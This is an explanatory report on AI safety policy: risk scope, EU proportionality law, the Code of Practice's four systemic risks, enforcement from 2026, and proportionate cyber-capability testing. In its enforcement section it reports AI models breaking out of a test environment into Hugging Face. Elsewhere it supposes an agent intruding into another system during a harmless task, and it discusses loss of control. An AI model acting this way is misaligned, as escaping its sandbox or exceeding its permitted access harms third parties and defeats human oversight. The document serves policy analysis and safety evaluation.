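# How the range of AI risks considered shapes proportionate safety policy

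## Risk scenarios, proportionality and a worked example

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and company rules meant to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence. Some of these harms happen every day, such as when a hiring program marks down women or a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money. Others have never happened, such as a mass-casualty attack with a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, or a permanent loss of human control over very capable systems. No policy can deal with every harm, so drafters have to choose which to consider. That choice influences who must comply, what they must do and whether the rules seem worth the burden.

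Harm means damage to people, to their property or rights, or to the environment. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does not define harm, but its definition of a "serious incident" shows which harms the legislators had in mind: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 3*, also defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

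Probability is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters, since a 1% chance per year is far more than a 1% chance per century. Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs, in deaths, money or some other unit. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million is an expected harm of $5 million a year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000 for the advice to rank risks in this way and to spread effort in proportion. Reliable numbers are often unavailable, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code is voluntary, and developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with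 the AI Act.

A risk scenario describes a path from an AI system to a particular harm, including who or what causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks such paths into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the paper's example, the hazard is a model with knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same breakdown fits a hiring case, where the hazard is a model trained on a company's past decisions, the event is the rejection of a qualified applicant, and the consequence is a lost job opportunity. The scope of a policy or assessment is the set of scenarios it considers.

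### From everyday harm to extinction

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) arranges AI risks by severity. The lower end covers harms to particular people or communities, such as crashes of self-driving cars, biased lending and leaks of personal data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused such harm or nearly did. Here, "everyday harm" means harm of this kind that ordinary use of AI already causes.

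Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, but definitions differ on how large. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, which is more than 800 million people. Chin gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to use a five-level scale whose top level, "catastrophic", starts above 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An event that killed two million people would be catastrophic on that scale but might fall well short of Grey and Segerie's threshold. Calling a risk catastrophic, or denying that it is, therefore means little without a stated threshold.

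Existential risk, the most severe kind, is the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. It falls within catastrophic risk, and a scale with an open-ended top level does not separate the two. The distinction matters because people can learn from a disaster they survive. Grey and Segerie argue that existential risks call for prevention because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. They add that people disagree about how much attention such scenarios deserve relative to harms already occurring.

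A scale like that of Saeri and colleagues helps readers compare harms as different as a discriminatory decision and a pandemic by placing them on one range. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors for different kinds of harm may not match. For example, a global "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale also orders harms by severity alone. Frequent small harms can together exceed the expected harm of a rare disaster, so a comparison of policies has to account for both severity and frequency.

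### The proportionality test

Proportionality is the requirement that a measure suit its aim, burden people no more than an equally effective alternative would, and not be excessive for its benefit. Burden covers what the measure costs those subject to it, in money, time, access and lost use. In EU law the requirement binds legislators and regulators. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, an article on the testing of AI models, name its parts as follows:

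- A measure is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim and reaches at least a minimum level of effectiveness.
- It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective.
- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The test is much older than AI policy. A well-known application is the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called Fedesa after the animal-health federation that brought the case. In 1988 the Council, the body of national ministers, had banned certain hormones in livestock farming. Fedesa and several companies objected under each part of the test. They argued that the ban was unsuitable because nobody could enforce it and it would create a black market. They said it was unnecessary because information and advice would calm consumers just as well.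 They also called it excessive because traders would lose a great deal of money for little public gain.

The Court rejected all three objections. Other methods of control were available, and it was not obvious that a partial ban would do better against a black market. The aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses to the traders.

Whether a milder measure is "equally effective", and so whether a stricter one is necessary, depends on the aims it has to achieve. Leaflets and labels might have been enough if the Council had only wanted to allay unfounded fears. But the Council also wanted to remove barriers to trade between countries with different rules, while protecting health, and the Court accepted that information could not achieve that.

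Courts review a measure's proportionality without redoing the whole calculation. In Fedesa, the judges asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective, because the Council had wide discretion in farm policy. Mougan and colleagues note that regulators likewise keep some discretion where the assessment is complex and technical. Sources also differ on how benefits and harms must balance. According to the glossary entry *Proportionality* by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, judges check that a measure's benefit exceeds the harm it causes. The version in Mougan and colleagues is more lenient towards the regulator, since it allows a burden that somewhat exceeds the benefit but does not clearly outweigh it. A measure whose estimated burden slightly exceeds its benefit could therefore pass this test even if it failed ACA-Europe's.

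### The precautionary principle

The test assumes that someone can estimate the benefit of a measure. For many AI scenarios the estimates are poor, and the precautionary principle applies instead. It permits protective action before the science of a risk is complete. In the much-quoted version from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends it to human, animal and plant health, and Mougan and colleagues describe it as binding on EU administration generally.

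The European Commission allows precautionary action only after officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect and evaluated the available data, and only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Fear alone is not enough, and decisions must not be arbitrary. Officials can act without proof of cause and effect or a calculated probability. They should also give due weight to the views of a minority of scientists, provided that minority is credible.

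Officials taking a precautionary approach may impose a ban, but they may also fund research, warn the public or decide to do nothing. Any measure they adopt must meet the usual standards of risk management: it must be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar fields, based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and reviewed as the science develops. The proportionality test therefore still applies, but officials may include harms for which the evidence is incomplete.

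The Commission also said that proportionality is easier to judge for immediate risks, but that officials must also count effects that appear ten or twenty years later or fall on future generations. It added that precaution can shift the burden of proof to producers. The law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The Commission allowed that officials might ask the same of other producers case by case, but declined to make this a general rule. Requiring an AI model to be tested before release similarly shifts part of the burden to its developer.

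### Four decisions that scope affects

The scope of a policy affects at least four decisions: whom to regulate, what triggers a duty, which measure to choose, and how much evidence to require before acting.

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, from deployers, who use AI systems in their work. A policy against discriminatory hiring has to reach deployers, who may number many thousands, whereas a policy against AI-assisted weapons development can focus on the few companies whose models are capable enough to help. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to its duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

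The same choice tends to determine what triggers a rule. The AI Act presumes that its most demanding model rules cover any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training compute is a rough sign of capability, so the threshold makes some sense where the danger grows with capability. The chairs warned that it might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced. For a hiring program, training compute is nearly irrelevant, because a small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. A sensible trigger would be how an employer uses the model.

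Chin matches kinds of risk with ways of managing them. Measures against deliberate misuse include identity checks on customers and stronger security around the model, while those for accidents include clearer accountability and analysis of what caused past failures. Identity checks do little about an honest bank with a biased lending model, but an assessment that considers only misuse will not reveal that gap.

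The two ends of the range differ most in the evidence available. Everyday harms lead to complaints, court cases and incident reports, and a regulator can wait for these and still act in time to prevent most of the harm. Regulators have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The European Commission's Code leans towards acting early. It invokes the precautionary principle and asks developers to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. A drafter considering only everyday harms has less reason to accept such extrapolations as evidence.

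### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its figures are round to make the arithmetic easy to check. They are not estimates of any real risk or the price of any real measure.

This example compares two harms. Harm A consists of 1,000 incidents a year, such as wrongful refusals of credit, each costing $100,000, for $100 million a year. Harm B is a single disaster that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year and would cost $1 trillion. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year, ten times that of A, although almost every year passes without the disaster.

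A government is considering three measures, with these yearly costs and effects:

- Measure X, audits of firms that use AI, costs $30 million and halves harm A.
- Measure Y, testing of the largest models before release, costs $200 million and cuts the expected harm from B by 30%.
- Measure Z, a duty to report incidents, costs $60 million and cuts A by 20% and B by 10%.

The net benefit of a measure is the expected harm it prevents, counting only harms in scope, minus its cost. With both harms in scope, Z prevents $20 million of expected harm from A and $100 million from B, and costs $60 million, so its net benefit is $60 million. The table gives every result in millions of dollars a year. Its last column uses a lower probability for B.

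| Measure | Only A in scope | Only B in scope | Both in scope | Both in scope, B at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: audits | +20 | −30 | +20 | +20 |
| Y: model testing | −200 | +100 | +100 | −170 |
| Z: incident reporting | −40 | +40 | +60 | −30 |

The first three columns of figures describe the same world, with the same measures at the same costs, and differ only in which harms are in scope. An official who considers only harm A will recommend audits and reject model testing and incident reporting. One who considers only harm B will recommend those two measures and regard audits as a waste of $30 million. When both harms are in scope, all three measures are worth their cost.

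The legal test of proportionality leads to the same result. If only harm A is in scope, model testing is unsuitable because it does nothing to prevent A. Incident reporting is suitable but not necessary, because audits prevent more of harm A for half the money. If harm B is also in scope, both objections disappear, because testing now serves one of the aims and audits, which have no effect on B, can no longer replace reporting. A company that complains of a disproportionate burden may therefore disagree with the regulator about scope, even though both accept the same test and figures.

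Now suppose that harm B has a yearly probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%. Its expected harm drops to $100 million a year. Model testing prevents $30 million of that at a cost of $200 million, and incident reporting prevents $30 million across both harms at a cost of $60 million. Both fail, even though nobody has removed anything from scope. The probability at which model testing breaks even, p, is the one at which the harm prevented equals the cost:

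0.30 × p × $1,000,000 million = $200 million

This gives a p of about 0.067% a year, or one chance in 1,500. Incident reporting, which also helps somewhat against harm A, breaks even at 0.04%.

Ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence about which probability is right. The chance of such a decade is about 99% if the true figure is 0.1% a year, and about 99.9% if it is 0.01%. Because these chances are so close, two officials who disagreed at the start would have little reason to agree at the end. They would have to argue from other evidence or use one of the decision rules devised for disputed probabilities.

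Scope and probability are thus separate assumptions, and either can reverse a recommendation. But leaving a scenario out has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero. With both harms in scope and the probability of harm B set to zero, the results are +20, −200 and −40, the same as in an assessment that considers only A. In practice, though, others can challenge an official's written estimate of zero, but they can easily miss an omission.

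The main good reason to leave a risk out of a report is that someone else is dealing with it. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. They explained that the report was meant to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. The omission therefore does not imply that they consider bias improbable.

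However, when different agencies handle different harms, they may reject a worthwhile measure that helps against several of them. Suppose harm B has a probability of 0.05% and each harm is assigned to a different agency. The agency responsible for A correctly calculates that incident reporting would lose $40 million a year, and the agency responsible for B correctly calculates a loss of $10 million. Both reject it, even though it would prevent $70 million of expected harm a year across the two harms at a cost of $60 million.

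## The European Union's list of four systemic risks

The AI Act applies its strictest model rules to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The articles of the Act define systemic risk in general terms but do not list the risks. The independent experts who drafted the Code of Practice wrote that list, which largely determines which scenarios the developers of the most capable models have to study.

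The final Code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts also included large-scale discrimination. Its removal started a dispute about the meaning of "systemic" in the Act, which the final text only partly settles.

### One definition, two readings

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints the definition, which is Article 3(65) of the Act. A systemic risk has to meet these conditions:

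- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on the model.

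The word "specific" is difficult because it can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a risk counts only if it arises from capabilities that the most advanced models have and lesser models lack. On the broad reading, the condition mainly identifies which models are covered, so any serious and widespread harm from one of the most capable models can count, including harm that results from the number of people it reaches.

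Discrimination, for example, fails the narrow test because small, old models can discriminate too, but it can pass the broad one because thousands of companies may build on the newest model and inherit its biases.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, argued for the broad reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI). It relied on the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. According to CDT, Recital 110 gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risks, and the Act assumes that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT also objected that the narrow reading adds a second requirement. The model must already be advanced enough to fall under the rules, and each risk must also be traceable to what makes the model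 advanced.

The article favours the narrow reading on one point. It lists reach as a reason why an impact is significant, which is a separate condition, so wide use alone cannot make a risk specific to advanced capabilities. But a strict version of the narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the recital, because discrimination would be an odd example if "specific" meant "found only in the most advanced models". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not override its articles, so the text leaves room for both readings.

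### From six risks to four

The table shows how the main list changed.

| Text | Risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Main list |
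| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Example in a list of other risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Example that providers must draw on when they look for further risks |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) presents its criteria as uncertain, asking readers what should make a risk systemic and which risks to add. It also asks how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with intimate images made without consent.

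The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have signatories treat five "selected" risks as systemic and only consider others, including major accidents, privacy breaches and sexual abuse images. It made automated AI research, previously listed separately, part of loss of human oversight. Discrimination stayed among the selected risks. For each risk they identified, including discrimination, providers would have to define a risk tier that they would regard as unacceptable.

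However, anyone who read the Act's definition strictly could object to the entry, because it described discrimination as a risk from model "propensities", meaning tendencies, whereas the definition refers to capabilities.

In March 2025 the drafters did read it more strictly. They said they had cut the list to four to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the dropped risks serious, but considered other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws better suited to them. The laws they named were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest "gatekeeper" companies.

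The same draft required risk tiers only for the selected risks. A provider would add another risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Once discrimination was off the list, a provider could therefore leave it out altogether, and a provider that chose to include it no longer had to define a level it would not accept.

Large-scale discrimination became optional only in March, though some later accounts misdate this change. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, write that the second draft had already made it optional. That draft created the optional class, which may explain the confusion, but its text did not include discrimination in that class.

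The drafters then partly reversed this narrowing. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that companies received a revised version in June 2025 that broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. The final July text keeps these wider categories as a starting point for each provider's own search for risks, but the list of risks that every provider must assess still has four entries.

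### How the final procedure works

Under Measure 2.1 of the final Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, a provider identifies systemic risks as follows:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model might pose, starting from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on a long set of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. It also takes account of past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
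2. It examines the nature of each risk (Appendix 1.2) and its possible sources (Appendix 1.3).
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever the earlier steps produced.

Most of the filtering happens in Appendix 1.2, which turns the conditions in the Act's definition into "essential characteristics", beginning with the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Other features, such as whether the risk grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off chain reactions or is hard to reverse, are only "contributing characteristics". The Code thus treats reach as secondary, much as the narrow reading would. But its glossary does not define "specific", and the provider is the first to interpret the term.

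Appendix 1.3 gives more support to the broad reading. It lists discriminatory bias and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk, along with capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", an entry missing from the March draft. A provider must consider these sources, but a risk from one of them must still pass the test of specificity.

The descriptions of the four specified risks also limit what counts. Cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, so help with an ordinary phishing email would not normally count. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The March draft mentioned large-scale fraud under this heading, but the final description does not. A provider could still identify fraud as a systemic risk through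 its own search.

### What a place on the list changes

Much of the process is the same however a provider identifies a systemic risk. The provider develops scenarios in which the risk might materialise, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors and for improvements in the model. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

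Two rules apply only to the four specified risks. The provider cannot rule these risks out at the start, and Measure 4.1 requires it to define risk tiers for them. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what the model can do, although they can also include its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

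The March draft included a sample tier for cyber offence to show the format. A model would reach the tier if it could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. The drafters noted that the security measures required before a model reached this tier did not yet exist. A company that adopts such a tier commits itself in advance, and outsiders can test whether its model has reached it.

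For any other systemic risk, a provider may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A developer can rank models by how much of a cyberattack they can carry out, but bias does not increase in such clear steps. The March draft also let companies define tiers purely by harmful outcomes or expected harm, which would have suited discrimination better. The final text always requires tiers to include a description of capabilities, so they work best for the risks already on the list.

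Torchio and Goodger welcome the final Code, saying that it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. The Code has dropped the distinction from the duty to assess a risk once a provider has identified it, but still distinguishes between risks for identification and tiers.

### How scenarios affect the amount of testing

Duties can also vary within each risk on the list. Appendix 2 relaxes some of them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk when compared with a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full procedure or have been on the market before the Code came out. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

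The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

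If a model qualifies, its provider does not need to have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk before release, or to give outside evaluators free access afterwards to help monitor the risk.

Suppose a company's chatbot has passed the full procedure, and the company then releases a new version. The new version does no better on cyber benchmarks, but customers can now let it run commands on their own computers with little supervision. If the company's only scenario for cyber offence is a criminal asking for attack code, it will see nothing new and may conclude that the new version qualifies. If it also considers an AI agent breaking into another system while carrying out a harmless task, it has a materially different scenario, and the new version does not qualify.

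In this example the benchmark scores are the same and the model has hardly changed. Only the first condition, or possibly the general clause about other reasonable grounds, would reveal the difference. A company that imagines fewer scenarios can therefore test less. However, the Code's standard is what the company could "reasonably foresee", and the AI Office may judge that it should have foreseen more. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

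### Discrimination under the procedure

Another invented case involves a risk outside the list of four. Thousands of companies use an advanced model in products for recruitment, lending and customer service, and the model rates applications lower when the applicant writes in a particular dialect.

The provider must consider the model's bias, because non-discrimination is among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The risk easily meets two of the essential characteristics, since the model affects a large number of people across the EU market and its bias spreads to every product built on it. Whether the risk counts as systemic therefore depends on whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

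The provider can argue that discrimination is not "specific" to advanced capabilities, since older and smaller models also discriminate. But CDT cites research that found larger models can be more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understand it better. This is evidence that some forms of bias get worse as models grow, but not that only the most advanced models have them. The finding is enough to call the risk "specific" if that means advanced capabilities make it worse, but not if it means that they alone create it.

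If the provider decides that the risk is not systemic, the procedure ends there, and the provider does not have to develop scenarios, set a limit or bring in outside evaluators for that risk. It must still keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessment, which the AI Office can ask to see.

If the provider decides that the risk is systemic, the full procedure applies. The provider would have to model how the bias spreads from one employer to the next, test for it and decide how much is acceptable. It might set a maximum difference between the ratings of applications that are identical except for dialect. If the model exceeded that limit, the provider could not release it until it had fixed the problem. Whether the Code requires a note in the files or sets a condition for release therefore depends on how one word is interpreted.

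### The dispute over fundamental rights

CDT's main practical objection was that the other laws the drafters named leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, the finished products, and not to the models inside them. A product can contain a very advanced model and still fall outside the Act's rules for high-risk uses. Even when those rules apply, CDT argued, the product's maker must address only risks it can reduce through design or technical information, and it can seldom change a model that another company trained.

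CDT found similar limits in other EU laws. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, and the Digital Markets Act does not require such assessments. How the GDPR applies to a trained model depends on the case. CDT also argued that the AI Act's rules for models were clearly meant to cover fundamental rights, since the serious incidents that providers must report include breaches of those rights. In its view, the March draft departed from that intent by making it optional to assess these risks.

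CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the responsible commissioner, added the support of groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights organisation 5Rights. It objected to the Code's treatment of child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and discrimination. The signatories rejected the argument that the Code should stay close to companies' existing safety frameworks, because most of those frameworks neglected the same harms.

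The letter also reported that negotiators of the Act had written to the Commission on 25 March 2025. They included the rapporteur who led the European Parliament's work on the bill, the shadow rapporteurs from other parties, and representatives of the Spanish presidency of the Council. According to the letter, they held that systemic risks are significant because of their reach or their foreseeable negative effects, and that the definition did not need to be narrowed further by severity. Their view is evidence of what the legislators intended, but it cannot change the Act's text.

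Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for sharing models, also objected to the selected risks. In its comment *EU AI Act*, it said companies should concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

In their statement on the final text, the Code's chairs called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They had drafted the duties with only 5 to 15 providers in mind, and they asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) also described the safety section as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. On this view, a few developers should handle the risks that only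 their models make possible, while other laws deal with particular uses.

This division of labour is sensible, because an employer knows how it uses a hiring tool and the model's developer often does not. The gaps CDT lists in other laws do not refute the chairs' reading of the definition, since they may be a reason to amend those laws. But they weaken the chairs' claim that those laws are better suited to the task. That claim has become harder to defend because the EU has since postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses to December 2027. Until then, a provider that finds that discrimination is not a systemic risk can point to fewer duties on others to address it.

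Heavy duties are easier to justify when they fall on a small group of large companies, but the size of the group does not determine which risks those duties should cover. The same 5 to 15 companies could assess a fifth risk. Torchio and Goodger ask for discrimination to be added when the Code comes up for review, by 2027 at the latest. Discrimination is already among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the most important change would be to add it to Appendix 1.4.

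### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. These powers apply whether or not a provider has signed the Code, since a provider that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

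The Commission has not presented enforcement as limited to the four risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports a Commission announcement that the most advanced providers must address risks including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. This list is broader than the interpretation the chairs had asked for, though a press announcement does not settle what the law means.

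The European Commission says that technical dialogues with providers are its first tool of choice and that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. Borak (2026) reports in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that observers expected the Commission to begin with safety and security.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. That is more than the chairs' figure of 5 to 15 because the requests also covered general-purpose models without systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article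 55 duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies.

The requests came weeks after security incidents at several large AI companies. In July OpenAI had confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that Brando Benifei, a rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called for more active enforcement. 高 also describes new complaint channels for the public, companies that build on models and whistleblowers. Someone who believes a widely used model discriminates can now complain to the AI Office, which might then have to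 decide what "specific" means.

Staffing may limit how often the AI Office challenges a provider's omission of a risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an assessment by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which says planned staff and budgets look inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The four specified risks take less effort to check, because an official can see at once whether a provider has defined the required tiers. To challenge the omission of any other risk, the official has to re-examine the provider's judgement that it was not systemic.

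## How much testing the European Union can ask for

A list of systemic risks determines which dangers a provider must study, but not how thoroughly. To assess cyber offence, a provider could spend an afternoon asking its model security questions, or three months watching it attack a copy of a company's network. The AI Act requires testing, and EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate, so the AI Office has to decide how much testing it can insist on.

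The AI Office held workshops on this question, which led to a method that Mougan and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026. The method applies the three-part proportionality test to model evaluations. An evaluation must be informative enough to be suitable, no more burdensome than an equally informative alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than its information is worth. Nine of the 22 authors list the AI Office as an affiliation, but they wrote in a personal capacity, and the article does not bind the Commission.

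### Information and burden

Mougan and colleagues judge how informative a test is by four criteria:

- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information, messy inputs and human behaviour.
- **Sensitive:** it detects meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes, or that none does, cannot do this.
- **Specific:** it measures something that matters to the risk, such as an ability an attacker would need.
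- **Rigorous:** it follows the standards of measurement science, so that the result is valid and reliable.

A test can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the article sets no pass mark.

The burden of a test has two parts, intrusiveness and resources. Intrusiveness is how much the test interferes with the provider's business, systems or users, for example by exposing sensitive parts of a model or interrupting a service. Resources include the staff time, data and computing power needed to develop and run the test. The same test is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far a provider caused its own constraints, so a company that left only two weeks for testing before a launch would have weak grounds for complaining about lack of time.

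### Comparing tests

In the following invented example, a regulator wants to know whether a model could help an attacker find unknown flaws in software. The scores show how informative each test is about that scenario, and the regulator considers any score below 20 too low to be useful.

| Test | Cost | Informativeness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A: general-knowledge quiz | €1,000 | 5 |
| B: multiple-choice questions on security | €5,000 | 25 |
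| C: finding flaws planted in a program | €40,000 | 50 |
| D: attack on a mock company with actors as staff | €90,000 | 45 |
| E: attack on a copy of a real network | €250,000 | 80 |

Test A is unsuitable because it reveals too little. Test D costs more than twice as much as C and reveals less, so C "dominates" it and the regulator has no reason to require D. Tests B, C and E form what economists call the Pareto frontier, because each is more informative than any cheaper test. The final step, balancing, is choosing among these three. Moving from C to E gains 30 points for €210,000, but the regulator cannot tell from the table whether that is worth the money.

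The article's diagram shows each testing method as a curve, because evaluators can run the same method with more tasks or better tools. The best method for a quick check may not be the best for a thorough one. Mougan and colleagues also warn that no single score can capture how informative a test is. One test may be more realistic and another more precise, so someone has to decide whether realism or precision matters more.

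### Three tests of one scenario

The article's worked example is a malicious actor who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code, which anyone can read. The article compares three benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tests models on a version of the Nginx web server with 14 deliberately planted flaws. The model sees the files that contain a flaw and has up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggers it. Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article.

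*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use tools, on 25 real software systems with 40 flaws that had earned their finders rewards of $10 to $30,485. The agent has to find, exploit or repair a flaw. In one system, a successful attack deletes another customer's project. Evaluators can vary the hints from none to the full report of the flaw.

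*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. In the main task, the agent reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that triggers it, crashing the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

| Benchmark | What a failure suggests | What a success suggests | Model fees for a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model is unlikely to find such flaws without help | Little, since real attackers do not start with the right files | About $1 to $327 |
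| BountyBench | Which step the agent cannot do, and with how much help | The agent can do that step on a real system | $78 to $862 for all three kinds of task |
| CyberGym | The agent cannot turn a description into a working trigger | It can do so across many projects | About $3,000 |

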